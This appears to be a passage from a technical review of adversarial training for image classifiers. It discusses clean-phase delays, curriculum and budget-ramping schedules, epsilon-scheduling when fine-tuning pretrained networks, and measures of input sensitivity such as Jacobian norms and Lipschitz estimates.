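In all the experiments with a fixed number of epochs, a longer clean phase means a shorter adversarial phase, so every comparison changes both. The shorter adversarial phase may explain why the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results appear to conflict, without any special effect of clean training. It reduces robustness if the network is still learning from new adversarial examples, as happened with the longer delays on ImageNet, but helps if the network has begun to memorise them, as with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the last epoch.

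Zhou and Pei's comparison avoids part of this problem, since the adversarial phase appears to be the same length with and without the clean start. Its weakness is that the network with the clean start gets more training in total.

To separate the two, an experimenter could train a third network that skips the clean phase and runs only the shorter adversarial phase, with a learning-rate schedule compressed to fit. If it did as well as the delayed network, the clean epochs would have contributed nothing. In *Ignition Phase*, a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one 124, so 20 clean epochs took about as long as three adversarial ones, and the whole delayed run took as long as 83 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. A fair comparison on training time would therefore use an 83-epoch adversarial baseline. Gupta and colleagues came close to such a test with a shortened regular run,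 which took 9.5 hours, against 7.8 for the full-length delayed run. They report that the shortened runs did slightly worse against attacks with large budgets. The delayed run therefore held a small advantage even over a regular run that took somewhat longer, though this is again a result for one WideResNet on one dataset.

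## Experiments that raise the attack gradually or start from a pretrained model

When adversarial examples replace clean ones at a switch point, the attack goes from nothing to full strength between one batch and the next. Several groups have tried making this change gradual, either by weakening the first attacks or by starting with a tiny perturbation budget. This makes little difference for some networks, but it determines whether others learn anything. The extreme cases are networks already trained on a different task.

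### Weakening the attack while the budget stays the same

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) start with easy training material and make it harder by increasing the number of PGD steps in the attack. Lesson 0 is clean training, lesson 1 uses one step, and so on up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. After each epoch, they run every attack up to the current number of steps on a validation set and count the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. If this count hasn't risen for ten epochs, they restore the best weights so far and add a step.

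The step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so lesson 1 is FGSM with the full budget of 8/255. The network still goes straight from unaltered pictures to full-size changes. Later lessons use a more careful search for damaging changes, but the changes get no larger.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected that more steps don't always make a stronger attack, because the steps can overshoot. They measured directly how much an attack still has to gain, using a quantity they call the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

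$$c(x^k)=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\rangle$$

Here $x^0$ is the original picture and $x^k$ is the picture after $k$ steps. The angle brackets denote the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. The first term is the largest value this sum could take for any allowed change, given the current gradient, and the second is its value for the present change. Suppose a picture has two pixels, the budget is 1 and the gradient is (3, −2). If the attack has raised the first pixel by 1 and left the second unchanged, then $c = 5-3 = 2$, which is how much the sum would grow if the attack also lowered the second pixel by 1. When $c=0$, no small change would raise the loss further, to a first approximation.

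In their training schedule, the attack on each picture stops once $c$ falls below a threshold that shrinks with the epoch $t$:

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, $c_{\max}$ was 0.5 and $T'$ was 100 epochs out of 120, so the threshold was 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that such training approaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is small, up to an error proportional to the remaining FOSC value, which is a reason to want well-converged attacks late in training. But the proof assumes that the loss has a single smooth peak within each picture's budget, which isn't guaranteed for a real network.

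Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, based the strength of the attack on how easily the network is fooled instead of on the epoch. PGD stops a chosen number of steps (possibly zero) after the network first misclassifies the picture. If the network keeps classifying the picture correctly, PGD runs for the full number of steps. The network therefore trains on mild examples while it is easy to fool, and the examples get harder as it becomes more robust, without a preset schedule.

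Zhang and colleagues' argument for mild examples applies directly to a switch after clean training. They trained a small network on unaltered pictures from two CIFAR-10 classes, then looked at the output of one of its inner layers. The two classes were well separated on clean pictures but heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD. They mixed much less when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network struggles to fit labels to such a mixture, and that full-strength examples can therefore ruin training.

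### Results of weaker early attacks

Cai and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 scored 65.9% with their full method, compared with 45.4% with ordinary adversarial training. They counted a test picture as correct only if the network still classified it correctly under PGD with anything from 1 to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks built on other networks.

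The full method had two other ingredients, though. Each batch mixed attacks of every strength up to the current lesson, and the network rounded each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the picture. Their own tests with parts of the method removed show where the gain came from:

| Training method | Accuracy without rounding | Accuracy with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.4% | 46.3% |
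| Mixed attack strengths, no curriculum | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Curriculum | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum and mixed attack strengths | 2.9% | 65.9% |

The curriculum alone lowered accuracy by four points. With mixed attack strengths, the network classified 73.4% of pictures correctly against attacks of up to seven steps, but it failed badly against almost all attacks beyond those used in training.

Rounding makes the stronger attacks look much weaker. The brightness levels are about 16/255 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can usually choose between only two rounded values for each pixel. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can make PGD fail. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. It's hard to know how much of the 65.9% is real robustness.

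Wang, Ma and colleagues retested the curriculum alongside their own schedule. The last column is for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that uses the same pixel budget.

| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network, ordinary | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8-layer network, curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| 8-layer network, FOSC schedule | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
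| WideResNet, ordinary | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| WideResNet, FOSC schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The curriculum's 20-point lead shrank to a fraction of a point under PGD, and the curriculum fell behind under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The FOSC schedule gained two to three points under PGD and a point or less under Carlini-Wagner. The WideResNet comparison is still weak, because Wang, Ma and colleagues probably copied the accuracies for ordinary training from Mądry and colleagues without retraining the network. The figures match wherever the two papers used the same attack.

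A simpler experiment from the same paper replaced the first 20 of 120 PGD epochs with FGSM. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, which suggests that strong attacks are unnecessary at the start. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspect that strong early attacks are also harmful. FOSC values were much lower at epoch 10 than later, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the attack. However, FOSC can never exceed $2\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so a network whose loss barely changes with its input gets a low value however poor the attack is. A network at epoch 10 may well be like that, which would also explain the low values.

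Later assessments mostly find that raising the attack strength gradually improves clean accuracy. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concluded that curriculum methods improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues found that a curriculum often raised clean accuracy over ordinary PGD training but gave no consistent gain in robustness. Zhang and colleagues claim higher clean accuracy for their method, but only competitive robust accuracy.

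There is also evidence that strong attacks at the start of training can improve robustness. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) gave each training image its own attack budget and tested whether to begin with a phase in which all images share one budget. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the shared phase raised accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps from 13.7% to 24.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 68.8%. A ResNet-18 gained 3.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy. The shared phase may just have meant more training at large budgets, so the result doesn't show that the timing matters, but it fits the idea that weaker attacks early in training favour clean accuracy.

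### Raising the budget from zero

An even simpler approach keeps the same attack and increases its budget linearly. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2020) raised the budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) reports that the gains for ResNets were limited, whereas Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2023) found that a linear increase improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers. The 2025 paper also cites Ding et al. (2020), in which a linear increase helped only at large budgets such as 24/255.

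Ordinary adversarial training can fail completely when the attack budget is large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that on MNIST, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, the loss on attacked training digits didn't fall at all once the budget exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference, but raising the budget by 0.01 per epoch solved the problem. The resulting network correctly classified 98% of clean digits and 91% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.4, compared with only 15% of attacked digits at the same test budget for a network trained at a constant 0.3.

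Raising the attack budget gradually failed on CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear and exponential schedules with various settings, but the networks either reached poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Taking a network already robust to a smaller budget and jumping straight to the larger one worked on both datasets. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 and then for five more epochs at 16/255 had 32% robust accuracy at 16/255 and 75% clean accuracy, compared with 18% and 87% for a network trained only at 8/255. A jump from 8/255 to 32/255 gave 16% robust accuracy at 32/255, but only 33% clean accuracy.

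Starting from clean-trained weights did not work at these budgets. To see why, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along the straight line between a network's starting and final weights. When training started from random weights with a large budget, the curve was not bowl-shaped, so gradient descent may not reach the good solution. The curve was nearly bowl-shaped between weights robust to a small budget and weights robust to a larger one. Each plot covers only one line through a very large space of weights, but the plots are consistent with the training results.

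Some of these successes were illusory. With a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier should beat guessing. But a network trained at that budget appeared to classify 80% of attacked digits correctly. PGD with more, smaller steps reduced this accuracy to 30%, and another version of PGD reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network trained with budgets up to 0.4 remained robust under the same stronger attacks.

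### Delayed learning in pretrained networks

Most networks in practical use don't start from random weights. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large dataset, replaces its output layer with a randomly initialised one, and trains the whole network on a smaller dataset with different classes. Most public pretrained networks were trained only on clean images, so fine-tuning them on adversarial examples in effect introduces those examples partway through training, after a clean phase on another task.

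Ngnawé and colleagues tested this with six such networks. The vision transformers ViT and Swin and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 had learned from labelled ImageNet pictures. The other two were versions of ViT and ConvNeXt trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions. The five new tasks covered aircraft variants, car models, bird species, dog breeds and the broad collection of objects in Caltech. Training lasted 50 epochs. The attacks used APGD, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

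Fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget from the first epoch often performed poorly, which Ngnawé and colleagues call suboptimal transfer. With ViT and Swin, even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with clean fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and in the worst cases final accuracy was below 5%.

In clean fine-tuning, validation accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. Under attack, it stays near zero for a while. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay as the time until clean validation accuracy passes 5%. At an attack budget of 4/255, adaptation began around epoch 10 for Caltech, around epoch 25 for Cars and after epoch 30 for Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and some runs never passed 5%. The delay had a correlation of more than 90% with the loss in final accuracy.

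Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the delay causes the loss by leaving fewer epochs for learning before the run stops at epoch 50, though they leave open whether other causes contribute. Their explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because a larger budget or a harder task could cause both the delay and the poor final result. Training the delayed networks for longer, with the learning-rate schedule stretched to match, would show how much of the loss is permanent.

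In a fixed-budget run with Swin on Cars, the clean and adversarial losses were almost equal during the first 20 epochs, and the adversarial loss hardly fell. Accuracy was still very low, so the network was probably giving nearly the same scores to every picture. A network in that state is hard to attack only because its output barely depends on its input.

### A budget schedule for fine-tuning

To avoid the delay, Ngnawé and colleagues set the budget at epoch $t$ to $\alpha(t)\,\epsilon_g$, where $\epsilon_g$ is the target budget and

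$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

The method is called epsilon-scheduling. In the main experiments, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs ($T_1=12$), the attack budget then rises linearly for 25 epochs (until $T_2=37$), and the last 13 epochs use the full budget. For a target of 8/255, the budget rises by 0.32/255 per epoch, so the first attacks change each pixel by at most about a third of a brightness level. Setting $T_1=0$ gives the older schedule, in which the budget rises linearly from the start, and setting $T_1=T_2=0$ gives a fixed budget.

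They based these values on the hardest case they had seen, Swin on Aircraft. Clean fine-tuning there reached 90% of its final accuracy at epoch 11, and the average delay under a fixed budget lasted until about epoch 37.

Averaged over the six networks, the schedule changed accuracy as follows:

| Dataset and target budget | Clean accuracy, fixed | Clean accuracy, schedule | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, schedule |
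|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 6.4% | 69.2% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| Caltech, 4/255 | 65.4% | 81.0% | 43.0% | 48.9% |
| Cars, 4/255 | 25.7% | 82.4% | 14.2% | 45.3% |
| Birds, 4/255 | 47.2% | 77.4% | 23.6% | 34.6% |
| Dogs, 4/255 | 46.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 2.6% | 64.8% | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| Caltech, 8/255 | 50.4% | 75.5% | 25.7% | 33.6% |
| Cars, 8/255 | 4.7% | 77.3% | 2.5% | 28.5% |
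| Birds, 8/255 | 19.5% | 70.2% | 5.3% | 17.4% |
| Dogs, 8/255 | 20.0% | 59.0% | 5.7% | 8.6% |

These averages combine very different cases. With a target of 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt on Cars had 2.8% clean and 1.6% robust accuracy under a fixed budget, which is close to guessing among 196 classes. The schedule raised these figures to 90.9% and 74.1%. ViT on Caltech gained 10.6 points of clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy stayed at 41.7%. Swin on Dogs gained 10.8 points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

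The individual results suggest that the schedule improves robustness mainly by preventing runs from failing. At 4/255, 11 of the 30 fixed-budget runs reached at least 60% clean accuracy. The schedule raised robust accuracy by more than ten points in three of those 11 cases, changed it by less than one point in four, and lowered it by two to five points in the other four. Clean accuracy rose in all 30 cases. At 8/255, where fixed budgets failed far more often, the schedule also improved robust accuracy in nearly every case.

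Whether a network is a transformer or convolutional doesn't reliably predict how much it gains. Averaged over the five datasets at 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, gained 34.7 points of robust accuracy, while ViT, a transformer, gained only 5.8. ResNet-50 gained only 3.1, which agrees with the earlier reports of small gains for ResNets.

The comparison may be unfair to the fixed budget in one respect. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the fixed-budget runs and reused it for the scheduled ones, which seems to favour the fixed budget, but their search allowed only 30 minutes per configuration and dropped settings with poor early results. Runs with a long delay look poor early on by definition, so the search may have missed settings that would eventually have worked. Ngnawé and colleagues also ran no repeats with different seeds. Their significance tests compare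 the two methods across the 30 combinations of network and dataset, which are not independent of one another.

APGD, the attack used in testing, seems adequate. On Cars and Aircraft, the robust accuracy of the scheduled Swin networks was only 0.6 to 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD.

### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also proposed a measure that combines clean accuracy, robust accuracy and everything in between. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

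$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim U[0,\epsilon_g]}\big[\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon(f)\big]=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon(f)\,d\epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_\epsilon(f)$ is the accuracy of network $f$ under attack with budget $\epsilon$, and $U$ means that every budget in the range has equal weight. In practice they test at steps of 1/255 and join the results with straight lines. If the accuracies at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4/255 were 80%, 70%, 60%, 48% and 38% (invented figures), the averages of neighbouring pairs would be 75%, 65%, 54% and 43%. Expected robustness would be the mean of these averages, 59.25%.

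By this measure, the schedule did better in all 60 comparisons, including Swin on Dogs, where expected robustness at 4/255 rose from 44.2% to 48.5% although robust accuracy at the full budget fell. The measure is reasonable if the perturbations a network will face vary in size. It's less convincing against a deliberate attacker, because someone who can use 4/255 has little reason to stop at 1/255. In that case accuracy at the full budget is what matters, and a large gain in clean accuracy can raise expected robustness even when accuracy at the full budget falls.

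### Why a clean-trained start works in some experiments and fails in others

Gupta and colleagues switched abruptly to PGD after as many as 85 clean epochs, and their networks became robust. Abrupt switches can give much worse results in fine-tuning. The table shows results for Swin on Cars when the budget starts to rise at epoch $T_1$ and reaches its target at epoch $T_2$. The switch is abrupt when $T_1 = T_2$.

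| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Clean accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 12 | 78.4% | 48.2% | 68.0% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 26.0% |
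| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% | 78.1% | 26.6% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% | 81.0% | 12.1% |

After an abrupt switch at epoch 12 or 25, validation accuracy dropped to where it had been before any training and never recovered. A gradual rise from the same epoch avoided this completely. Even a rise over seven epochs, from 5 to 12, gave 48.2% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 29.5% for an abrupt switch at epoch 5. Since only the growth of the budget differs between these runs, the size of the first perturbations is the best-supported explanation for the collapse. (Single runs do vary. The fixed-budget run at 8/255 has 6.5% clean accuracy here and 13.2% in the main results.)

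The order of the budgets matters as well as their average size. Ngnawé and colleagues trained some networks with a budget drawn at random between zero and the target each epoch. These budgets average half the target, as the standard schedule does over its 50 epochs. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, random budgets gave 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, while the schedule gave 73.8% and 32.0%. On Caltech, the easiest of the tasks, the two methods were within two points of each other.

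Switching abruptly to adversarial examples at epoch 12, after clean fine-tuning, did more damage than using a fixed budget from the start. The new output layer's random initial weights are unlikely to explain this, because the layer had learned the new classes by then. The risk from random weights comes earlier, when the first gradients sent back into the pretrained network carry little useful information and adversarial examples could make this worse.

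Networks pretrained on adversarial examples provide a further test, because they also need a new output layer and also face a new task. These are the results for Aircraft at 4/255:

| Pretrained network | Clean accuracy, fixed | Clean accuracy, schedule | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, clean pretraining | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Swin, robust pretraining | 74.0% | 77.2% | 56.5% | 49.9% |
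| ConvNeXt, clean pretraining | 7.6% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| ConvNeXt, robust pretraining | 78.3% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, clean pretraining | 8.4% | 53.1% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50, robust pretraining | 63.1% | 66.5% | 41.8% | 36.2% |

Robustly pretrained networks can be trained with a fixed perturbation budget from the first epoch, so the failure requires features that a full-size perturbation can disrupt, not just a new output layer or a new task. This matches Shaeiri and colleagues' finding that training could jump to a large budget from robust weights but not from clean-trained ones. The schedule lowers the robust accuracy of robustly pretrained networks, probably because its 12 clean epochs undo some of their existing robustness. Earlier work on adversarial fine-tuning had treated robust pretraining as indispensable. With a schedule, Swin and ConvNeXt networks with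 clean pretraining come close to the clean accuracy of robustly pretrained ones, but the best robust accuracy in the table is still more than 20 points higher with robust pretraining.

A large first perturbation does more damage when the task is harder. On ImageNette, which consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes that the pretrained networks had already learned, Swin reached 94.2% clean and 66.2% robust accuracy with a fixed budget of 8/255, and the schedule added only about three points to each. The pretrained vision transformer in *Ignition Phase* also withstood an abrupt switch to adversarial training after 20 clean epochs. The datasets in that paper have at most 100 classes and at least 500 training images per class, whereas the fine-tuning datasets of Ngnawé and colleagues are small and most of their classes closely resemble one another. When Gupta and colleagues or Zhou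 and Pei switched from clean to adversarial training, the network kept the same task and output layer and had enough data to repair the features that the attack had disrupted.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge. When Gupta and colleagues switched late, the rate had already fallen too far for the network to adapt, and accuracy ended somewhat lower. The collapse in fine-tuning looks different. Its cosine schedule still leaves about 86% of the peak rate at epoch 12 of 50 (ignoring the short warm-up), so the updates had not become too small and may have been too large. A network that suddenly fails on every picture produces large gradients, and a few big updates could erase what it has learned. The experiments can't confirm this because every schedule used the rate tuned for a fixed budget. An abrupt switch with a temporarily reduced rate might do better.

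Ngnawé and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses automatically when to start the attack. The budget stays at zero until clean validation accuracy has changed by no more than 2% for five epochs, then rises linearly until the end of training. Gupta and colleagues used a similar rule, but they waited for the clean training loss to flatten and then raised the budget in one jump. For Swin on Cars at 4/255, the automatic rule gave 84.2% clean and 38.4% robust accuracy, compared with 84.7% and 43.2% for the hand-set schedule. Part of the lost robustness probably comes from reaching the full budget only at the end of training. The hand-set schedule that rose from epoch 25 to epoch 50 also reached it only at the end, and its robust accuracy was 24.8%.

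## Measurements of how sensitivity to the input changes during training

When a network trained on clean images is first given adversarial examples, how much its error rises depends on how strongly its scores respond to small changes in the pixels. Researchers can measure this sensitivity at any epoch, which helps when the error curves alone are hard to interpret. But the measures often disagree, and some can rise tenfold without any change in the network's predictions.

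### What each measure captures and misses

The norm of the input gradient adds up how fast the loss changes with each pixel value $x_j$:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1=\sum_j\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\Big|$$

Its value depends on how confident the network is as well as on how steep the scores are. For cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L=J(x)^\top(p-e_y),\qquad J_{kj}=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}$$

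Here $f_k$ is the score of class $k$, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $J$ is the Jacobian. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p-e_y$ is close to zero, so the loss gradient is tiny even if the scores change steeply with the input. Wu and Li (2024) make this point in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* when explaining why they penalise the Jacobian and not the loss gradient.

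The usual size of the Jacobian is its Frobenius norm:

$$\|J(x)\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{k,j}J_{kj}^2}$$

The Frobenius norm of the network's input-output Jacobian can be computed without labels. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that it gives the typical change in the output when small random noise is added to the image. An attacker picks the worst direction rather than a random one, so the norm describes average sensitivity better than vulnerability to attack.

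The Lipschitz constant $C$ covers the worst direction at the worst input. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, enclose it between two estimates:

$$\max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2\;\le\; C\;\le\;\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, $S$ is a set of pictures, and $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ in a simple network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The lower estimate misses any steep region away from the pictures in $S$. The upper estimate assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum at the same time, which rarely happens. In a toy problem with two inputs, Khromov and Singh could search the whole input space and found a constant of about 144, compared with a lower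 estimate of 136 and an upper estimate of 389. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two estimates were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, so the upper estimate is useless there as a measure of actual sensitivity.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measure the outputs that an attacker could reach. For a given picture and budget, they find limits on the lowest and highest value of each score and multiply the ranges:

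$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i^{\max}-y_i^{\min}\big)$$

This measure is the volume of a box that contains every reachable output. Finding the tightest box takes hours for sizeable networks, so training uses a looser one that a graphics card can compute quickly. The volume can mislead even when the box is tight. If nine scores can each move by 1 and the tenth by 200, the volume is 200. If all ten can move by 2, the volume is 1,024, although no score can change much. The box also counts movements in which all scores rise together, which don't change the prediction.

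Rescaling affects all measures based on raw scores. Multiplying the last layer's output by ten leaves the predicted classes unchanged, but the network's Jacobian norm and Lipschitz constant grow tenfold, and with ten classes the output volume grows by a factor of ten billion. Novak and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the Jacobian of the predicted probabilities, but this shrinks towards zero on images the network classifies with high confidence. Multiplying the scores by ten can therefore raise the Jacobian norm of the scores while lowering that of the probabilities.

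A fairer measure divides by the margin. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, show that, to a first approximation, the length $d^*$ of the smallest change that fools the network satisfies

$$d^*\;\ge\;\frac{\min_{k\neq y}|f_y(x)-f_k(x)|}{\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F}$$

With a margin of 4 and a Jacobian norm of 2, the right-hand side is about 1.41. A tenfold rescaling raises the margin to 40 and the norm to 20, leaving the right-hand side unchanged.

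### From the input gradient to the loss under attack

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the attacked loss is therefore

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

Suppose that the clean loss is 0.05, the budget is 8/255 and the gradient norm is 50, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacked loss is then about

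$$0.05+\frac{8}{255}\times 50\approx 0.05+1.57=1.62$$

The probability of the correct class falls from about 95% to 20%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each one adds only about 0.0005 to the loss on average.

Sensitivity to the input explains the jump in training loss when adversarial examples replace clean ones, as in the curve of Gupta and colleagues. Since the network's weights barely change at that moment, the jump is about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, or 1.57 in the example. For the same network, the recorded loss rises by only 0.36 if attacked pictures have 23% of the weight in the loss, as in the mixed batches of Kurakin and colleagues. An attack budget starting at 0.32/255, as in the first step of the fine-tuning schedule of Ngnawé and colleagues, would add only 0.06.

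The formula also suggests that training mainly reduces sensitivity immediately after the switch. In the example, sensitivity accounts for 97% of the attacked loss, so the optimiser can lower that loss much more by reducing the gradient than by improving the fit to clean pictures. A penalty on the gradient norm can have a similar effect without any attack. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) gives training recipes that replace adversarial training with such a penalty. One recipe raises the penalty's weight linearly over five epochs, much as other methods gradually raise the attack budget.

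The approximation can be badly wrong, even in the example above. Suppose there are only two classes and the scores are linear in the pixels. A clean loss of 0.05 means that the network gives the wrong class a probability of 4.9%, and its margin is about 3. The norm of the loss gradient is 4.9% of the norm of the margin gradient, so the margin gradient must have a norm of about 1,025. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can then reduce the margin by 32, from 3 to −29, which gives a loss of about 29 instead of the estimated 1.62.

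Real scores aren't linear over the whole budget, so 29 is no more reliable as a forecast. But if the scores are linear, the first-order estimate is never too high, because cross-entropy rises faster as the margin shrinks. The estimate can be far too low for a network that has become very confident during a long clean phase. Late in that phase, the gradient norm may fall because confidence is growing, while the network remains just as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

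Nonlinearity in the scores causes a different error. A ReLU network's scores are exactly linear within a small region around a picture, but a perturbation of 8/255 may cross many such regions. The gradient at the original picture then gives little information about the loss at the edge of the perturbation budget. In an extreme case, an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks failed almost completely against multi-step attacks.

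### How sensitivity grows in clean training

Khromov and Singh tracked both Lipschitz estimates while fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a small, simplified version of MNIST. Both estimates rose throughout training and levelled off only late. In a network with 256 units per hidden layer, the lower estimate grew 63-fold and the upper one 66-fold. With 65,536 units, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold respectively. They report the same upward trend for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, using subsets of the training images because calculating the lower estimate on the full set takes almost as much computation as an entire training run.

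Some of this growth in sensitivity may simply reflect larger output scores. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified pictures get larger, so a network can always reduce it by becoming more confident. However, Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with mean squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so rising confidence can't be the whole explanation. Some growth is also unavoidable, because a freshly initialised network gives nearly the same output for every picture and its outputs have to differ more before it can separate the classes.

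They also derived a simple limit on the growth. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and loss gradients no larger than $B$, the upper bound on the constant after $T$ steps follows

$$C_T\propto B\eta T$$

The formula therefore allows sensitivity to be higher after more clean epochs, but does not imply that sensitivity will be higher, and the measured curves flatten.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models the upper estimate as changing continuously during training, with random disturbances from the choice of pictures in each batch. The thesis includes a proposition on unbounded growth near convergence. Such growth doesn't necessarily conflict with the flattening that Khromov and Singh saw, since a quantity can grow without limit and still be almost flat over any run of ordinary length. The larger problem is that the upper estimate, which the model describes,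 can be far from the true Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a later review by Luo and two colleagues, calls the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training an open problem that only a few studies have begun to explore.

Output volume changes less regularly. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained small networks on Iris, a dataset of four measurements from each of 150 flowers, and found no clear trend in sensitivity from epoch to epoch. They chose those runs as examples of undesirable behaviour, so the plots may not be typical. The volume is also the product of all the output ranges, so moderate fluctuations in several ranges combine into a large fluctuation in volume.

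### Sensitivity and the clean gap

Novak and colleagues tested whether less sensitive networks generalise better. They trained thousands of fully connected networks with different widths, depths, optimisers and other settings, and kept those that classified every training picture correctly (or at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100). They measured the Jacobian norm of the predicted probabilities, averaged over test pictures. Networks with a smaller norm had a smaller clean gap on all four datasets. Training error was practically zero in all of these networks, so a smaller gap meant a lower test error.

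The relationship also held when only one factor changed at a time. Random labels and full-batch training made networks more sensitive and widened the generalisation gap, while data augmentation and ReLU units did the opposite. The Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well, as one would expect if raw scores differ in scale between networks.

These comparisons between finished networks don't carry over to a single training run. In the early epochs of clean training, the Lipschitz estimates rise steeply while the network goes from guessing to classifying most test pictures correctly, even though the more sensitive of two finished networks tends to be the worse one. The norm is also unreliable for individual pictures. Novak and colleagues found that the pictures with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified pictures had norms many orders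 of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, presumably because the network was confidently wrong.

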